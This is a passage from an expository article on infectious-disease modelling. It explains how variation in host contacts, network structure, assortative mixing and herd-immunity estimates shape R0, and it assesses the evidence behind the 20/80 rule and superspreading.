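For variation to raise R0, hosts must also keep their traits from when they catch the infection until they pass it on. Suppose everyone in the gonorrhea model took on the habits of a randomly chosen person when they became infected. Core members would still catch gonorrhea more often, but the average new case would have only 0.59 contacts, and the infection would die out. Real habits do not change so completely, but they can change quickly relative to the length of an HIV infection. May and Anderson reported that gay men in London averaged 10.5 partners a year in 1986 and 4.8 in 1987, after education campaigns.

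Some measured differences between hosts are due to chance. *Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading*, a study of three sites in Uganda, attributes about half of the variance in mosquito bites between people to chance in their surroundings and the rest to lasting differences. If someone's luck when they catch malaria doesn't affect how many mosquitoes bite them later, only the lasting half should raise R0. A measured CV² of 2 would then double, rather than triple, the number of human cases per human case. Surveys that count contacts over a short period are especially likely to include this chance variation and so overestimate R0.

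### Contacts that last

So far, every contact of an infected host has been with someone new. In a network of lasting contacts, one of them is the host that passed on the infection, and it cannot catch it again while it is still infected. A host with n contacts therefore has only n − 1 left to infect. Hosts with n contacts are also n times as likely to catch the infection as hosts with one. If T is the probability that an infected host infects a given susceptible contact before recovering, then

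R0 = T × mean(n × (n − 1))/mean(n) = T × (mean(n²)/mean(n) − 1).

This formula applies to networks with few closed loops, in which a host's contacts rarely know each other. The subtraction matters most when hosts have few contacts. If everyone has two, each new case caught the infection from one and can infect only the other, so R0 cannot exceed 1 even if transmission is certain. Two contacts with new people could give an R0 of 2. With 20 contacts each, the corresponding limits are 19 and 20. *Models of epidemics* gives another reason why infections spread more slowly through repeated contacts than through random ones. Each time a host infects a regular contact, it has one fewer susceptible contact for the rest of its infection.

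In a network, variation in the number of contacts raises R0. If every host has four contacts, R0 is 3T, where T is the probability that an infected host infects a given contact, so the infection can spread only if T is above 33%. If 80% of hosts have two contacts and 20% have twelve, the average is still four, but R0 is 7T and the threshold falls to 14%.

### Can the threshold disappear?

Increasing the variation further can make the threshold as low as one likes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that it falls to zero in some very large networks. They wanted to explain a puzzle about computer viruses much like the one about gonorrhea. Data on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed that many persisted for months after antivirus software was available, yet infected only a tiny share of computers. In a model with equal hosts, every such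 virus would need an R0 only just above 1.

In their model, as in gonorrhea, hosts return to being susceptible when they recover. The spreading rate, s, is the rate at which an infected host infects each susceptible contact, multiplied by the average duration of infection. The model treats the contacts of an infected host as random draws weighted by their own number of contacts and, unlike the network formula above, does not subtract the infector. An infection can therefore persist if s exceeds

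mean(n)/mean(n²).

If all hosts have about the same number of contacts, the threshold is 1/mean(n). Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated such a network, with an average of six contacts, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* and found a threshold of 0.164, close to the predicted 1/6.

A scale-free network has no typical number of contacts. The share of hosts with n contacts is roughly proportional to n raised to a negative power. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, this power is −3, so hosts with 20 contacts are one eighth as common as hosts with 10. As the network grows, hosts with more and more contacts appear. The mean number of contacts settles at six, but the mean of its square grows without limit, so the threshold tends to zero.

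Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the threshold vanishes for powers between −2 and −3. Steeper declines give a positive threshold, and beyond −4 the infection behaves much as it does among equal hosts. According to *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, the threshold vanishes for powers between −2 and −3 regardless of which hosts are linked to which.

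A threshold of exactly zero requires an infinite network. In the simulated type of network, the best-connected of N hosts has about 3√N contacts. Cutting off the distribution there gives these approximate thresholds:

| Hosts in the network | Contacts of the best-connected host | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 95,000 | 0.03 |

All of these thresholds are below the 0.17 for equal hosts with six contacts each, but none is close to zero. Making the network a million times larger only cuts the threshold to about a third of its original value.

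Infections that spread slowly would also be very rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that when the spreading rate, s, is low, steady prevalence in this network is about 2 × exp(−1/(3s)). That is 7% when s is 0.1 and 0.25% when s is 0.05. When s is 0.02, it is about one host in 9 million, so in a network of a million hosts the infection would soon disappear by chance. They considered this a natural explanation for the rarity of computer viruses. However, viruses would also be rare if only a small share of computers were vulnerable to them, and we cannot tell from prevalence data alone which explanation is right.

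Real networks may also have fewer very highly connected hosts than a scale-free network would. On the Swiss farms that Vidondo studied, the number of animals received followed a power law only between about 83 and 380 a year, and even there the fit was poor. Above 380, the number of farms fell exponentially, perhaps because very large numbers of contacts are hard to maintain. When the numbers fall this fast, the mean of the squares stays finite and the threshold stays above zero, however many farms there are.

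## Mixing between the core and the rest, and saturation of the core

An infection can spread when its R0 is above 1. How far it spreads, and in which groups, depends on how much the core mixes with everyone else and how soon the core's members are infected or immune. Two populations with the same R0 can therefore have very different numbers of cases.

### When people choose partners like themselves

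The two-group model of gonorrhea assumes proportionate mixing, so even core members find five sixths of their partners outside the core. Hethcote and Yorke doubted that this was always reasonable, because very active people may know how to find each other. In *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, they assumed that people have a fixed fraction e of their encounters within their own activity level and spread the rest proportionately. Mixing is proportionate when e is 0, and the groups never mix when e is 1.

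Suppose that e is 0.5 in the two-group model. A core member has 5 contacts while infected and keeps 2.5 of them for the core. The other 2.5 are spread over the whole population, and a sixth of those, or 0.42, also fall within the core. Doing the same for everyone else gives this next-generation matrix:

| New infections among | Caused by one core member | Caused by one other person |
|---|---|---|
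| Core | 2.92 | 0.04 |
| Everyone else | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| Both groups | 5.00 | 0.50 |

R0 is the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix, which is the larger solution of

R0² − 3.375 R0 + 1.25 = 0.

That is 2.95, compared with 1.25 under proportionate mixing, although nobody has more contacts than before. Core members now make up 54% of early cases instead of 17%, so the typical case has many more contacts.

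Solving the model for other values of e gives the following results:

| Fraction of contacts kept within the group (e) | R0 | Steady prevalence in the core | Steady prevalence among everyone else | Steady prevalence overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 28% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 54% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 67% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.58 | 78% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5.00 | 80% | 0% | 1.6% |

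As mixing becomes more assortative down the table, R0 keeps rising, but overall prevalence rises and then falls. A little assortative mixing increases infection outside the core as well, because so many more core members are infected. With more assortative mixing, core members have too few contacts outside the core to pass on much infection. When the groups never mix, R0 is highest and overall prevalence is lowest, because gonorrhea cannot persist outside the core by itself.

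Cutting all contact numbers to a quarter in that last case would bring R0 back to 1.25, and prevalence would be 20% in the core and only 0.4% overall. This may help explain why Hethcote and Yorke found that proportionate mixing usually made prevalence unrealistically high when they fitted their eight-group model to American data.

Simulated networks show the same pattern. In *Assortative mixing in networks*, Newman simulated networks of 100,000 hosts and measured the largest cluster of connected hosts, which limits how far an infection can spread. When well-connected hosts tended to link to each other, a large cluster formed at a lower average number of contacts. But when contacts were plentiful, the cluster stayed smaller than in networks where well-connected hosts linked mostly to poorly connected ones. Newman suggested that the well-connected hosts form a core that acts as a reservoir,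 sustaining an infection in a population otherwise too sparsely connected for it, and that most cases stay within this core.

### People who link the groups

When e is 0.9, only one in twelve of a core member's contacts is with someone outside the core, yet every infection outside the core can be traced back to such a contact.

These links also carry infection back into the core, and under proportionate mixing gonorrhea could not persist there without them. But once e exceeds 0.04, which is only a slight preference for similar partners, each infected core member has more than one contact with other members, and the core can sustain gonorrhea alone. The links are then no longer necessary for gonorrhea to persist, but they still carry it to people who would otherwise be free of it.

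*Sexual mixing patterns in the spread of gonococcal and chlamydial infections* (Aral, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) looked for such links among clinic patients in Seattle. In groups with low prevalence, gonorrhea was associated with having partners from high-prevalence groups, whereas chlamydia was associated with having partners within the group. This may be because chlamydia could sustain itself in the low-prevalence groups and gonorrhea could not.

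*Patterns of sexual mixing* (Aral, 2000), an editorial discussing the Seattle results, reported that mixing within groups accounted for most of the infections in both high- and low-prevalence groups. Direct mixing between the two accounted for fewer, and indirect links through "bridge populations" for remarkably few. Mixing between ethnic groups raised a person's risk, but few people did it, and those who did had few partners.

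These shares count only the last step in each chain of infection, so they can understate the importance of links between groups. If each case in a low-prevalence group infects an average of 0.9 others within it, one infection from outside leads to ten cases on average, including the first. Mixing within the group accounts for nine of them, but none of the ten would have occurred without the infection from outside.

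### How assortative are sexual networks?

In *Introducing pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent HIV acquisition* (2020), Hansson, Strömdahl and colleagues measured mixing among 368 men who have sex with men at a Stockholm testing clinic. The men averaged 15 partners a year. The researchers classed the third who had more than that as highly active. This group averaged 33 partners, and the rest averaged 6. From the men's answers about 1,424 casual partners, the researchers estimated assortativity (e) at 0.14, where 0 is proportionate mixing and 1 is complete separation. Setting e to 0.14 in the gonorrhea model would raise R0 from 1.25 to 1.63.

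In their own model of HIV, mixing mattered less. With the same delay before treatment, long-run prevalence was 4.6% under proportionate mixing, 5.0% with the measured mixing and 6.9% if highly active men had casual sex only with each other. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Unlike in the gonorrhea model, complete separation did not lower prevalence, probably in part because the highly active group was a third of the men rather than 2%.

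A survey of couples found a much stronger tendency to choose similar partners. In *Patterns of sexual mixing with respect to social, health and sexual characteristics*, Prah, Copas and colleagues (2014) used data on 943 heterosexual couples living together in England, with both partners answering for themselves. The correlation between their lifetime numbers of partners was 0.57, where 0 would mean random mixing. This figure is probably too high for casual partnerships. Prah and colleagues noted that these partnerships are short, have an important influence on transmission, and showed less assortative mixing in earlier research.

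### Why an unequal population saturates sooner

With an R0 of 1.25, a uniform population would settle at a prevalence of 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%, while the two-group model with proportionate mixing settles at 4.2%.

The difference arises because the core saturates first. Its share of new cases then falls, which lowers the average contact number of a new case from 1.25 to 1.08. At that level, each case causes one new infection on average when only 8% of contacts are with infected people, compared with 20% in the uniform population. Overall prevalence can be below 8%, because core members are more likely to be infected and have more contacts than others.

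So although variation in contacts raises R0, it also lowers the prevalence that goes with a given R0.

### Immunity that begins with the most active

Infections that leave lasting immunity have a counterpart to this early saturation. The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for an infection to decline without any control measures. If immunity is spread evenly, the threshold is 1 − 1/R0, the same formula as for steady prevalence in a uniform population. It applies to a perfect vaccine given to people at random, but not to immunity from infection, because people are not infected at random.

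If gonorrhea left lasting immunity, R in the two-group model would drop to 1 once 3.8% of people had been infected, including 28% of the core. Vaccinating people at random would have to cover 20% of the population to have the same effect.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, applied this reasoning to COVID-19. In their model, half the population had a normal level of social activity, a quarter had half as many contacts, and a quarter had twice as many. They also divided people into six age groups, using survey data on who meets whom. In each simulation, control measures reduced all contacts by the same factor from the start and ended only when the epidemic was over. They then found the mildest measures that would prevent a second epidemic, and counted how many people the first had infected.

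| Differences included in the model | Threshold if R0 is 2.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Age | 55.8% |
| Activity | 46.3% |
| Age and activity | 43.0% |

The version with activity alone is simple enough to check by hand. Let a be a person's activity relative to normal, and let Z measure how much infection the population has been exposed to so far. A person escapes infection with probability exp(−aZ). Activity affects both catching the virus and passing it on, so each person counts towards R in proportion to a², and

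R = R0 × mean(a² exp(−aZ))/mean(a²).

With an R0 of 2.5, R reaches 1 when Z is about 0.6. By then the virus has infected 26% of the least active people, 45% of those with normal activity and 70% of the most active, or 46% overall.

Britton and colleagues called their activity levels arbitrary and the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate. They expected most other differences, such as household size and population density, to lower the threshold further. They also assumed that immunity lasts, and said the effect of people changing their activity over time was unknown.

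### The dispute over COVID-19

Gabriela Gomes and colleagues estimated much lower thresholds in 2020. According to *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a review critical of lockdowns, the threshold was 10–25% for an R0 of 3 in one of their models and around 10–20% in another, which was fitted to actual outbreaks.

Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, set out the mathematics behind such figures. They let the number of contacts vary continuously, following a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can represent anything from slight to extreme inequality. As the most connected people become immune, those still susceptible are less likely to catch the virus and would infect fewer others if they did. If S is the share still susceptible, then

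R = R0 × S^(1 + 2CV²),

and the threshold is 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + 2CV²)). With an R0 of 3, it falls from 67% when everyone is alike to 31% when CV² is 1 and 15% when CV² is 3. If people differ only in how easily they catch the virus, the exponent is 1 + CV² and the threshold falls more slowly. Such differences leave R0 unchanged at a given average susceptibility, so a modeller who looks only at R0 would miss their effect.

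The dispute was largely about how much lasting variation there is. In *A note on variable susceptibility*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) considered the effect of differences in susceptibility almost impossible to measure. For an R0 of 3, thresholds of 10–25% would require a CV² in contacts of about 1.4 to 4.7.

Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, argued that Gomes and colleagues had assumed too much variation. They also objected that people's activity changes over time. Someone who goes to many gatherings one month may stay at home the next, and someone who avoided infection by isolating may later become unusually sociable. An early wave mostly infects those who are active at the time, so immunity is concentrated in the most active people only until others take their place.

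Tkachenko and colleagues therefore distinguished a temporary exponent from a lasting one. They estimated from the first wave in New York City and Chicago that R fell roughly as S to the power 4 or 5, and from studies of social contacts that only a power of about 2 would last. With an R0 of 2.5 and a power of 4, growth would stop once 20% of people had been infected, but a power of 2 gives a lasting threshold of 37%. On this view, this threshold is below the 60% expected in a uniform population, but the end of a first wave doesn't show that a city has reached it.

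They simulated the extreme case, in which no one was permanently more active than anyone else. Activity varied widely at any moment, but each person's level drifted back towards the average over about 150 days. R0 was 2.5, and control measures reduced transmission by 30% for the first 100 days. The epidemic did not restart immediately when the measures were lifted, but second and third waves followed as people's activity levels changed, bringing the total infected close to the 60% expected in a uniform population.

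### How the predictions fared

Tkachenko and colleagues used data up to June 2020 to predict that New York would have no second wave before September, even if it lifted every restriction. No wave came in those months, but this was an easy test because many people were still wearing masks and keeping their distance. Second waves reached both New York and Chicago in late autumn.

By early June, about 23% of New Yorkers had antibodies, and Tkachenko and colleagues estimated from deaths that 30% had been infected. The autumn wave is therefore evidence against a lasting threshold of 10–20%. The evidence is not conclusive, because colder weather may have raised R0 and with it the threshold. The wave is consistent with the 43% threshold estimated by Britton and colleagues, because the city had not reached that level.

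Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, had a largely uncontrolled first wave. Buss et al., in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, estimated from blood donors that about three quarters of the population had been infected by October 2020. Such a large outbreak is hard to reconcile with the lowest herd immunity thresholds. In the gamma model with an R0 of 3 and a threshold of 25%, an uncontrolled epidemic would infect about 45% of people. This total exceeds the threshold because many people are still infectious when R falls to 1.

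A second and deadlier wave began in Manaus in November 2020, as the more transmissible Gamma variant emerged. If three quarters of people had already been infected, the city was above even the 67% threshold for a uniform population with an R0 of 3. In that case, overestimating how much variation lowers the threshold cannot explain the second wave. Either immunity had waned, the new variant had changed the conditions, or the estimate of past infections was too high. *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2* (Wei, Musa and colleagues, 2022) reproduced both waves with a model in which the first wave infected only 30% of people and the second 40%. If that model is right, the first wave in Manaus is much weaker evidence against a low threshold.

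## The 20/80 rule: what was measured and what it means

In Hethcote and Yorke's two-group model, the core is 2% of the population and contributes two thirds of R0, but they chose its contact numbers for illustration. In *Heterogeneities in the transmission of infectious agents*, Woolhouse, Dye and colleagues (1997) looked for similar concentration in field data. From ten data sets on biting insects, infested water and sexual partners, they derived the 20/80 rule: the top 20% of hosts typically contribute at least 80% of R0.

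### Ten sets of data

Three of the data sets concern infections that insects carry. Researchers on Marajó Island in Brazil trapped sandflies, which spread the parasitic disease leishmaniasis to dogs, for one night at each of 60 households. Researchers in Papua New Guinea caught malaria mosquitoes at 477 households on up to nine nights, and those in Tanzania caught them at 50 households on an average of more than 15 nights.

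Five more concern schistosomiasis, a worm infection that people catch in fresh water where infected snails live. Observers recorded how often 883 people in three Malian villages and 1,015 people on two farms in Zimbabwe had contact with the water. The last two are national surveys of sexual behaviour in Britain and France. For 15,111 British adults, Woolhouse and colleagues subtracted the number of partners in the past year from the number in the past five years. This gave them an index of new partners over four years, a period they considered suitable for HIV. The French survey counted new partners in a single year, which is more relevant to gonorrhea and other bacterial infections.

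None of these data show who infected whom. To get from contacts to R0, Woolhouse and colleagues assumed that exposure and infectiousness both rise in proportion to contact. Someone who gets five times the average number of mosquito bites then contributes 5 × 5, or 25, times as much to R0 as an average person, as in Dye and Hasibeder's work on malaria. A household with 2% of the people and 10% of the mosquitoes contributes 25 × 0.02, or 0.5, on a scale where all households together would contribute 1 if mosquitoes bit everyone equally. A person's contribution is also proportional to the square of their number of water contacts or sexual partners.

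The sum of the contributions is R0 relative to its value in a population with the same average number of contacts but no differences between hosts. The Gini index measures how concentrated the contributions are. It is 0 if all hosts contribute equally and close to 1 if a single host contributes almost everything.

| Infection and place | What researchers counted | Relative R0 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
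| Leishmaniasis in dogs, Brazil | Sandflies per household | 3.43 | 0.82 |
| Malaria, Papua New Guinea | Mosquitoes per household | 3.89 | 0.86 |
| Malaria, Tanzania | Mosquitoes per household | 3.70 | 0.87 |
| Schistosomiasis, three villages in Mali | Contacts with water | 2.39 to 3.75 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Schistosomiasis, two farms in Zimbabwe | Contacts with water | 3.02 and 3.35 | 0.83 and 0.86 |
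| HIV, Britain | Partners over four years | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Bacterial infections, France | New partners in one year | 12.01 | 0.91 |

Variation therefore raised R0 two- to fourfold for the infections that depend on insects or snails, and 12- to 14-fold for the sexually transmitted ones. The British figure fits the formula 1 + CV². The standardized variance (CV²) of partner numbers was 12.82, and adding 1 gives 13.82. In the Malian village of Dogofry Ba, the standardized variance was 2.75 and relative R0 was 3.75. The figures for Papua New Guinea (4.01 and 3.89) do not fit the formula, probably because the variance counts every household equally while the calculation of R0 gives more weight to larger ones.

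Woolhouse and colleagues then set hosts' contributions to zero one at a time, starting with the largest. In nine of the ten data sets, removing the top 20% of people or households cut R0 by more than 80%. In France, only 13% of adults had a new partner that year, so removing them cut R0 to zero.

### Three claims under one name

The 1997 rule is about the share of R0 that hosts contribute. People often cite it for the different claims that 20% of hosts make 80% of contacts or that 20% of cases cause 80% of infections. Any one of the three can be true of a population when the other two are not.

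Suppose that numbers of contacts follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that most hosts have few contacts and the number of hosts falls by the same proportion with each step up in contacts. The top 20% of hosts have more than ln 5 ≈ 1.61 contacts each and 2.61 on average, so they make 0.2 × 2.61, or 52%, of all contacts. But a host's contribution to R0 grows with the square of its number of contacts. The average squared number of contacts is 7.81 in the top 20% and 2 in the whole population, so the top 20% contribute 0.2 × 7.81/2, or 78%, of R0.

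Because these hosts make 52% of contacts, they make up 52% of early cases under proportionate mixing. Causing 78% of infections therefore takes about half of all cases, and the top 20% of cases can be expected to cause only 42%.

The same calculation for three other populations gives quite different combinations. The gamma distribution in the last row belongs to the family of curves researchers used for contacts in the COVID-19 models.

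| Population | CV² of contacts | Share of contacts made by the top 20% of hosts | Share of R0 contributed by the top 20% of hosts | Share of infections expected from the top 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of hosts have 4 contacts, the rest have 1 | 0.56 | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Exponential distribution | 1.00 | 52% | 78% | 42% |
| Two-group gonorrhea model | 1.13 | 32% | 73% | 68% |
| Very unequal gamma distribution | 4.1 | 80% | 97% | 49% |

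The claim that 20% of cases cause 80% of infections is false in all of these populations. If contacts follow a gamma distribution and determine both exposure and infectiousness, the top 20% of cases cause at most 52% of infections on average, however unequal hosts are. This is because hosts with very few contacts seldom become cases, so most cases are fairly active. For 20% of cases to cause 80% of infections, something else must vary, such as how infectious people are once they have the disease.

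The literature often conflates these claims. *Assessing epidemic curves for evidence of superspreading* cites the 1997 study for the claim that the 20% most infectious index cases are typically responsible for at least 80% of transmission. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* defines the rule as 20% of primary cases causing 80% of secondary cases. *Individual variation in Plasmodium vivax malaria risk*, a review of malaria in places where the parasite *Plasmodium vivax* is dominant, applies the rule to who falls ill, with 20% of people suffering about 80% of the episodes. That describes the infections people receive, and implies nothing about the infections they pass on unless the same people do both.

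*Quantifying the Contribution of Hosts with Different Parasite Concentrations* uses a model to estimate that, in northern Ethiopia, about 3% of people infected with visceral leishmaniasis, a severe form of the disease, cause about 60% of transmission because they have far more parasites in their blood. The paper distinguishes this difference in infectiousness from the 20/80 rule, which concerns contact rates.

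### How unequal hosts must be

Woolhouse and colleagues also calculated how much variation the rule requires. They used a log-uniform distribution, in which as many hosts have between 1 and 10 contacts as between 10 and 100. The top 20% contribute at least 80% of R0 if CV² is above 1.083, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.74. The mathematician Klaus Dietz calculated a very similar CV² threshold of 1.109 for a gamma distribution. The exponential distribution has a CV² of 1, slightly below both thresholds.

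These requirements are modest. At the threshold, variation only about doubles R0, and the most active hosts in the log-uniform population have about 56 times as many contacts as the least active. For the top 20% of hosts to make 80% of *contacts*, a gamma distribution needs a CV² of about 4.1. A survey can therefore find that the top 20% make well under 80% of contacts while the original claim about R0 is still true.

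The exact CV² threshold depends on the shape of the distribution. The population in the first row of the table above follows the rule with a CV² of 0.56 and a Gini index of 0.60, the lowest Gini index at which the rule is possible. The two-group gonorrhea model has a CV² above both published thresholds but does not follow the rule, because its top 20% includes the small core and a much larger number of ordinary people who add little transmission. So a population can have a textbook core group whose removal would end the infection and still not follow the 20/80 rule.

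### What contact counts leave out

Contact counts only approximate transmission. Mosquitoes find some people more attractive than others, skin and genes may affect who catches schistosomiasis, and the risk of a sexual infection depends on what partners do. Woolhouse and colleagues argued that such differences would not lower R0 unless they were negatively correlated with contact. But they can change who belongs in the top 20%. *Exposure versus Susceptibility as Alternative Bases for New Approaches to Surveillance* reports a simulation of schistosomiasis in which the 20% of people most susceptible to infection produced 82% of the parasite eggs in one population. When the same people were ranked in three other ways, the top 20% produced only 59–67%.

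The squaring also depends on a perfect correlation between exposure and infectiousness. People catch schistosomiasis through skin contact with water and spread it by contaminating water, but someone who is often in the water may not contaminate it often. Woolhouse and colleagues had some evidence that the two are correlated, but treated their results as upper estimates of the effect on R0. If contacts determined only exposure and not infectiousness, the top 20% in the exponential example would contribute 52% of R0, the same as their share of contacts.

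Short observation periods cause a different problem by making people with the same habits look unequal. Suppose everyone finds a new partner at random, once every five years on average. In any one year, 82% of people would report no new partner, and the other 18% would seem to account for all transmission. The measured CV² would be 5, which implies a sixfold increase in R0, although the true CV² is zero and variation does not raise R0. The measured CV² would fall to 1 over five years and to 0.25 over 20 years.

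The French data are open to this objection because many of the 87% of adults without a new partner that year may have had new partners in other years. If the other 13% had all had the same number of new partners, relative R0 would have been 1/0.13, or 7.7. Differences among them raised it only to 12. The British data cover four years and give an even higher figure, so lasting differences in sexual behaviour probably explain much of the result, though neither survey can show how much. The sandfly data from Brazil are open to the same objection, because the traps stood at each house for only one night.

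Counting insects by household has the opposite effect, since it hides differences between people who live together.

It also matters whether the same hosts keep having the most contacts. For malaria and canine leishmaniasis, Woolhouse and colleagues found that differences between households in insect numbers changed little over one to about two years. They had no such information for water contacts or sexual partners.

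### Malaria, measured person by person

Guelbéogo, Gonçalves and colleagues (*Variation in natural exposure to anopheles mosquitoes*, 2018) caught mosquitoes inside houses in Burkina Faso and compared the DNA in their blood meals with that of the residents. About 20% of people provided 85% of the matched meals at the start of the malaria season, 76% at its peak and 96% at its end. In 25 of 30 comparisons within a household, a single person was the source of at least half the meals, which household counts like those of 1997 would not have shown.

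Some of the concentration is due to chance. The survey at the end of the season matched only about 110 meals to about 125 people. If those bites had fallen at random, the top 20% of people would still have received about 55% of them, though the observed share was much higher, at 96%. The people bitten most also changed over the season. The rank correlation between a person's bites at the start of the season and at its peak was only 0.24, and some of those with the most bites at the peak had few or none in the other surveys. Guelbéogo and colleagues calculated that uneven biting raised R0 by a factor of 4.2 to 8.4. They used all the variation they measured, but only lasting differences raise R0, so these factors are probably too high.

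*Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading* separates the two kinds of variation by following 330 Ugandan households for at least three and a half years. The largest 15–18% of nightly catches contained 82–85% of the mosquitoes, which is close to the 20/80 rule. The concentration varied with the amount of malaria. In months with few mosquitoes, 10% of households had 90% of them, and in months with many, 30% had 70%.

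When the researchers instead ranked households by how many mosquitoes they *consistently* attracted, the top 27% had 73% of the mosquitoes in Kanungu, the top 28% had 72% in Jinja, and the top 41% had only 59% in Tororo, where malaria was most intense. The researchers consider this weaker than the 20/80 rule, but these are shares of bites, and the 1997 rule is about shares of R0. They calculated from the lasting differences between households that uneven biting multiplies transmission by 2.73 in Kanungu, 2.6 in Jinja and 1.46 in Tororo, so CV² is 1.73, 1.6 and 0.46. By Dietz's condition for a gamma distribution, the top 20% would contribute at least 80% of R0 in Kanungu and Jinja, but not in Tororo. Jinja is borderline, because a gamma curve fitted to the same households gives a CV² of only 0.97.

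### Farms, mice and ticks

Livestock records avoid some of these problems because they cover every farm and distinguish buying from selling. Among Scottish cattle farms, buying and selling are uncorrelated, so variation in them does not raise R0. Yet *Epidemiological implications of the contact network structure for cattle farms* reports that 20% of farms contribute at least 80% of R0.

R0 can be strongly concentrated in a few farms even when variation between farms has not raised it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40% of farms each buy from 2.5 others a year and the rest never buy. Suppose also that 40%, chosen independently, each sell to 2.5 others and the rest never sell. Only the 16% of farms that do both contribute to R0, because a farm must buy to catch the infection from another farm and sell to pass it on. If every sale by an infected farm transmits the infection, R0 is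 0.16 × 2.5 × 2.5/(0.4 × 2.5), or 1, the same as if every farm bought from one other and sold to one.

On Swiss cattle farms, where buying and selling are correlated, Vidondo found that 11% of farms contribute 80% of R0. R0 is even more concentrated among more than 15,000 Scottish sheep farms. Volkova, Howey and colleagues (2010), in *Sheep Movement Networks and the Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, found that the top 20% contributed 93–99% of R0, depending on the year and on whether they counted trading partners, batches or animals. At most 65–70% of the top farms were still in the top 20% a year later. Removing the previous year's top 20% would still have cut R0 by 85–94%, because the farms that dropped out of the group contributed less to R0 than those that stayed.

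Results for wild animals vary more. In the Utah desert, researchers found that 20% of deer mice, which carry a hantavirus dangerous to people, made about 80% of the contacts. In Montana, Kuenzi and Luis (2023, *Food availability leads to more connected contact networks*) fitted mice with electronic tags and counted a contact whenever two were in the same small shed. They found that 20% of the mice made only 50% of the contacts. This contradicts the version of the rule about contacts, but not the version about R0. If 20% of hosts make half the contacts, and each makes four times as many as any other host, they contribute 80% of R0.

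Ticks are also very unevenly distributed among their hosts. *Co-feeding transmission in Lyme disease pathogens* describes a field survey in which 20% of yellow-necked mice fed 83% of the tick larvae. The same mice accounted for 72% of the occasions when young ticks of different stages fed together, during which an infected tick can infect its neighbours. Mice with many ticks of one stage tend to have many of the other, and this overlap is estimated to triple R0 for tick-borne pathogens.

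### The dispute over cattle that shed the most bacteria

Tests of the claim about cases have been less consistent. *E. coli* O157, a bacterium that can make people seriously ill, lives in cattle, and some infected animals shed far more of it than others. *Heterogeneous shedding of Escherichia coli O157 in cattle* (Matthews, Low and colleagues, 2006) fitted a model to data from 474 Scottish farms. Most groups of cattle had no detectable infection and a few had a lot. The model reproduced this pattern poorly when all infected animals were equally infectious. In the best-fitting versions, 20% of infections caused about 80% of transmission.

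The model assumed that infectiousness rises with some power of the bacterial count. It fitted the data about equally well whether lasting differences between animals explained all of the variation in counts or only 2% of it, because the fitted power rose from 0.5 in the first case to 3.6 in the second. The data therefore support large differences in infectiousness, but they do not show that high counts cause them.

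Spencer, Besser and colleagues (2015), in *'Super' or just 'above average'*, estimated the effect of high counts directly from natural infections in a research feedlot. Animals above the threshold that best separated high from low shedders were only 2.45 times as likely to transmit the infection as those below it, and 31.3% of infected animals were above it. If infected cattle differed in no other way, the top 20% would cause 34% of transmission. High shedding may also be temporary. *Genetic diversity and antimicrobial resistance among isolates of Escherichia coli O157* cites earlier research in which counts varied more within an animal over time than between animals.

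### Law, regularity or arithmetic?

The share of R0 contributed by a fifth of hosts varies too much for the 20/80 rule to be a law. It is 73% in the gonorrhea model, up to 99% on Scottish sheep farms, and probably well under 80% in Tororo. Dearing, who worked on the Utah deer mice, calls the rule "more a concept than a rule", according to the University of Utah.

The 20/80 rule is a real regularity when it describes how much hosts contribute to R0. It holds for infections spread by insects, water contact, sex and the livestock trade, and it can recur without a common biological cause. Contact rates are usually skewed, and when the same contacts expose a host and let it infect others, exposure and infectiousness multiply, so fairly ordinary inequality in contacts produces a strong concentration of transmission. The 80% figure has no special status, since Woolhouse and colleagues found *at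 least* 80%, and most skewed distributions with a CV² somewhat above 1 will exceed it.

For a population that nobody has measured, the rule is a reasonable first guess at how much of R0 comes from the top 20% of hosts, provided that hosts' contact rates differ a lot and the differences last. It cannot be used to estimate the size of R0, as the Scottish cattle farms show, or the number of infections that the top 20% of cases will cause.

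## Superspreading: variation between cases that leaves R0 unchanged

In the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a few patients infected large numbers of people. They shared no obvious traits that would have let doctors identify them in advance. Researchers also could not rank patients by number of contacts, as in the 1997 study behind the 20/80 rule, because the casual encounters that spread SARS are hard to count. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), by Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber, Kopp and Getz, therefore starts instead from the number of infections each case caused. *Moving beyond averages* (2006), by Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, explains the method in more detail.

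### A reproduction number for each case

The individual reproductive number, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the expected number of infections caused by a particular infected host. Its average over cases is R0. Many things affect it. Bus drivers meet more people than most, singing puts more droplets into the air, and a second respiratory infection can help the first one spread. The same person could have a high ν in one infection and a low one in the next.

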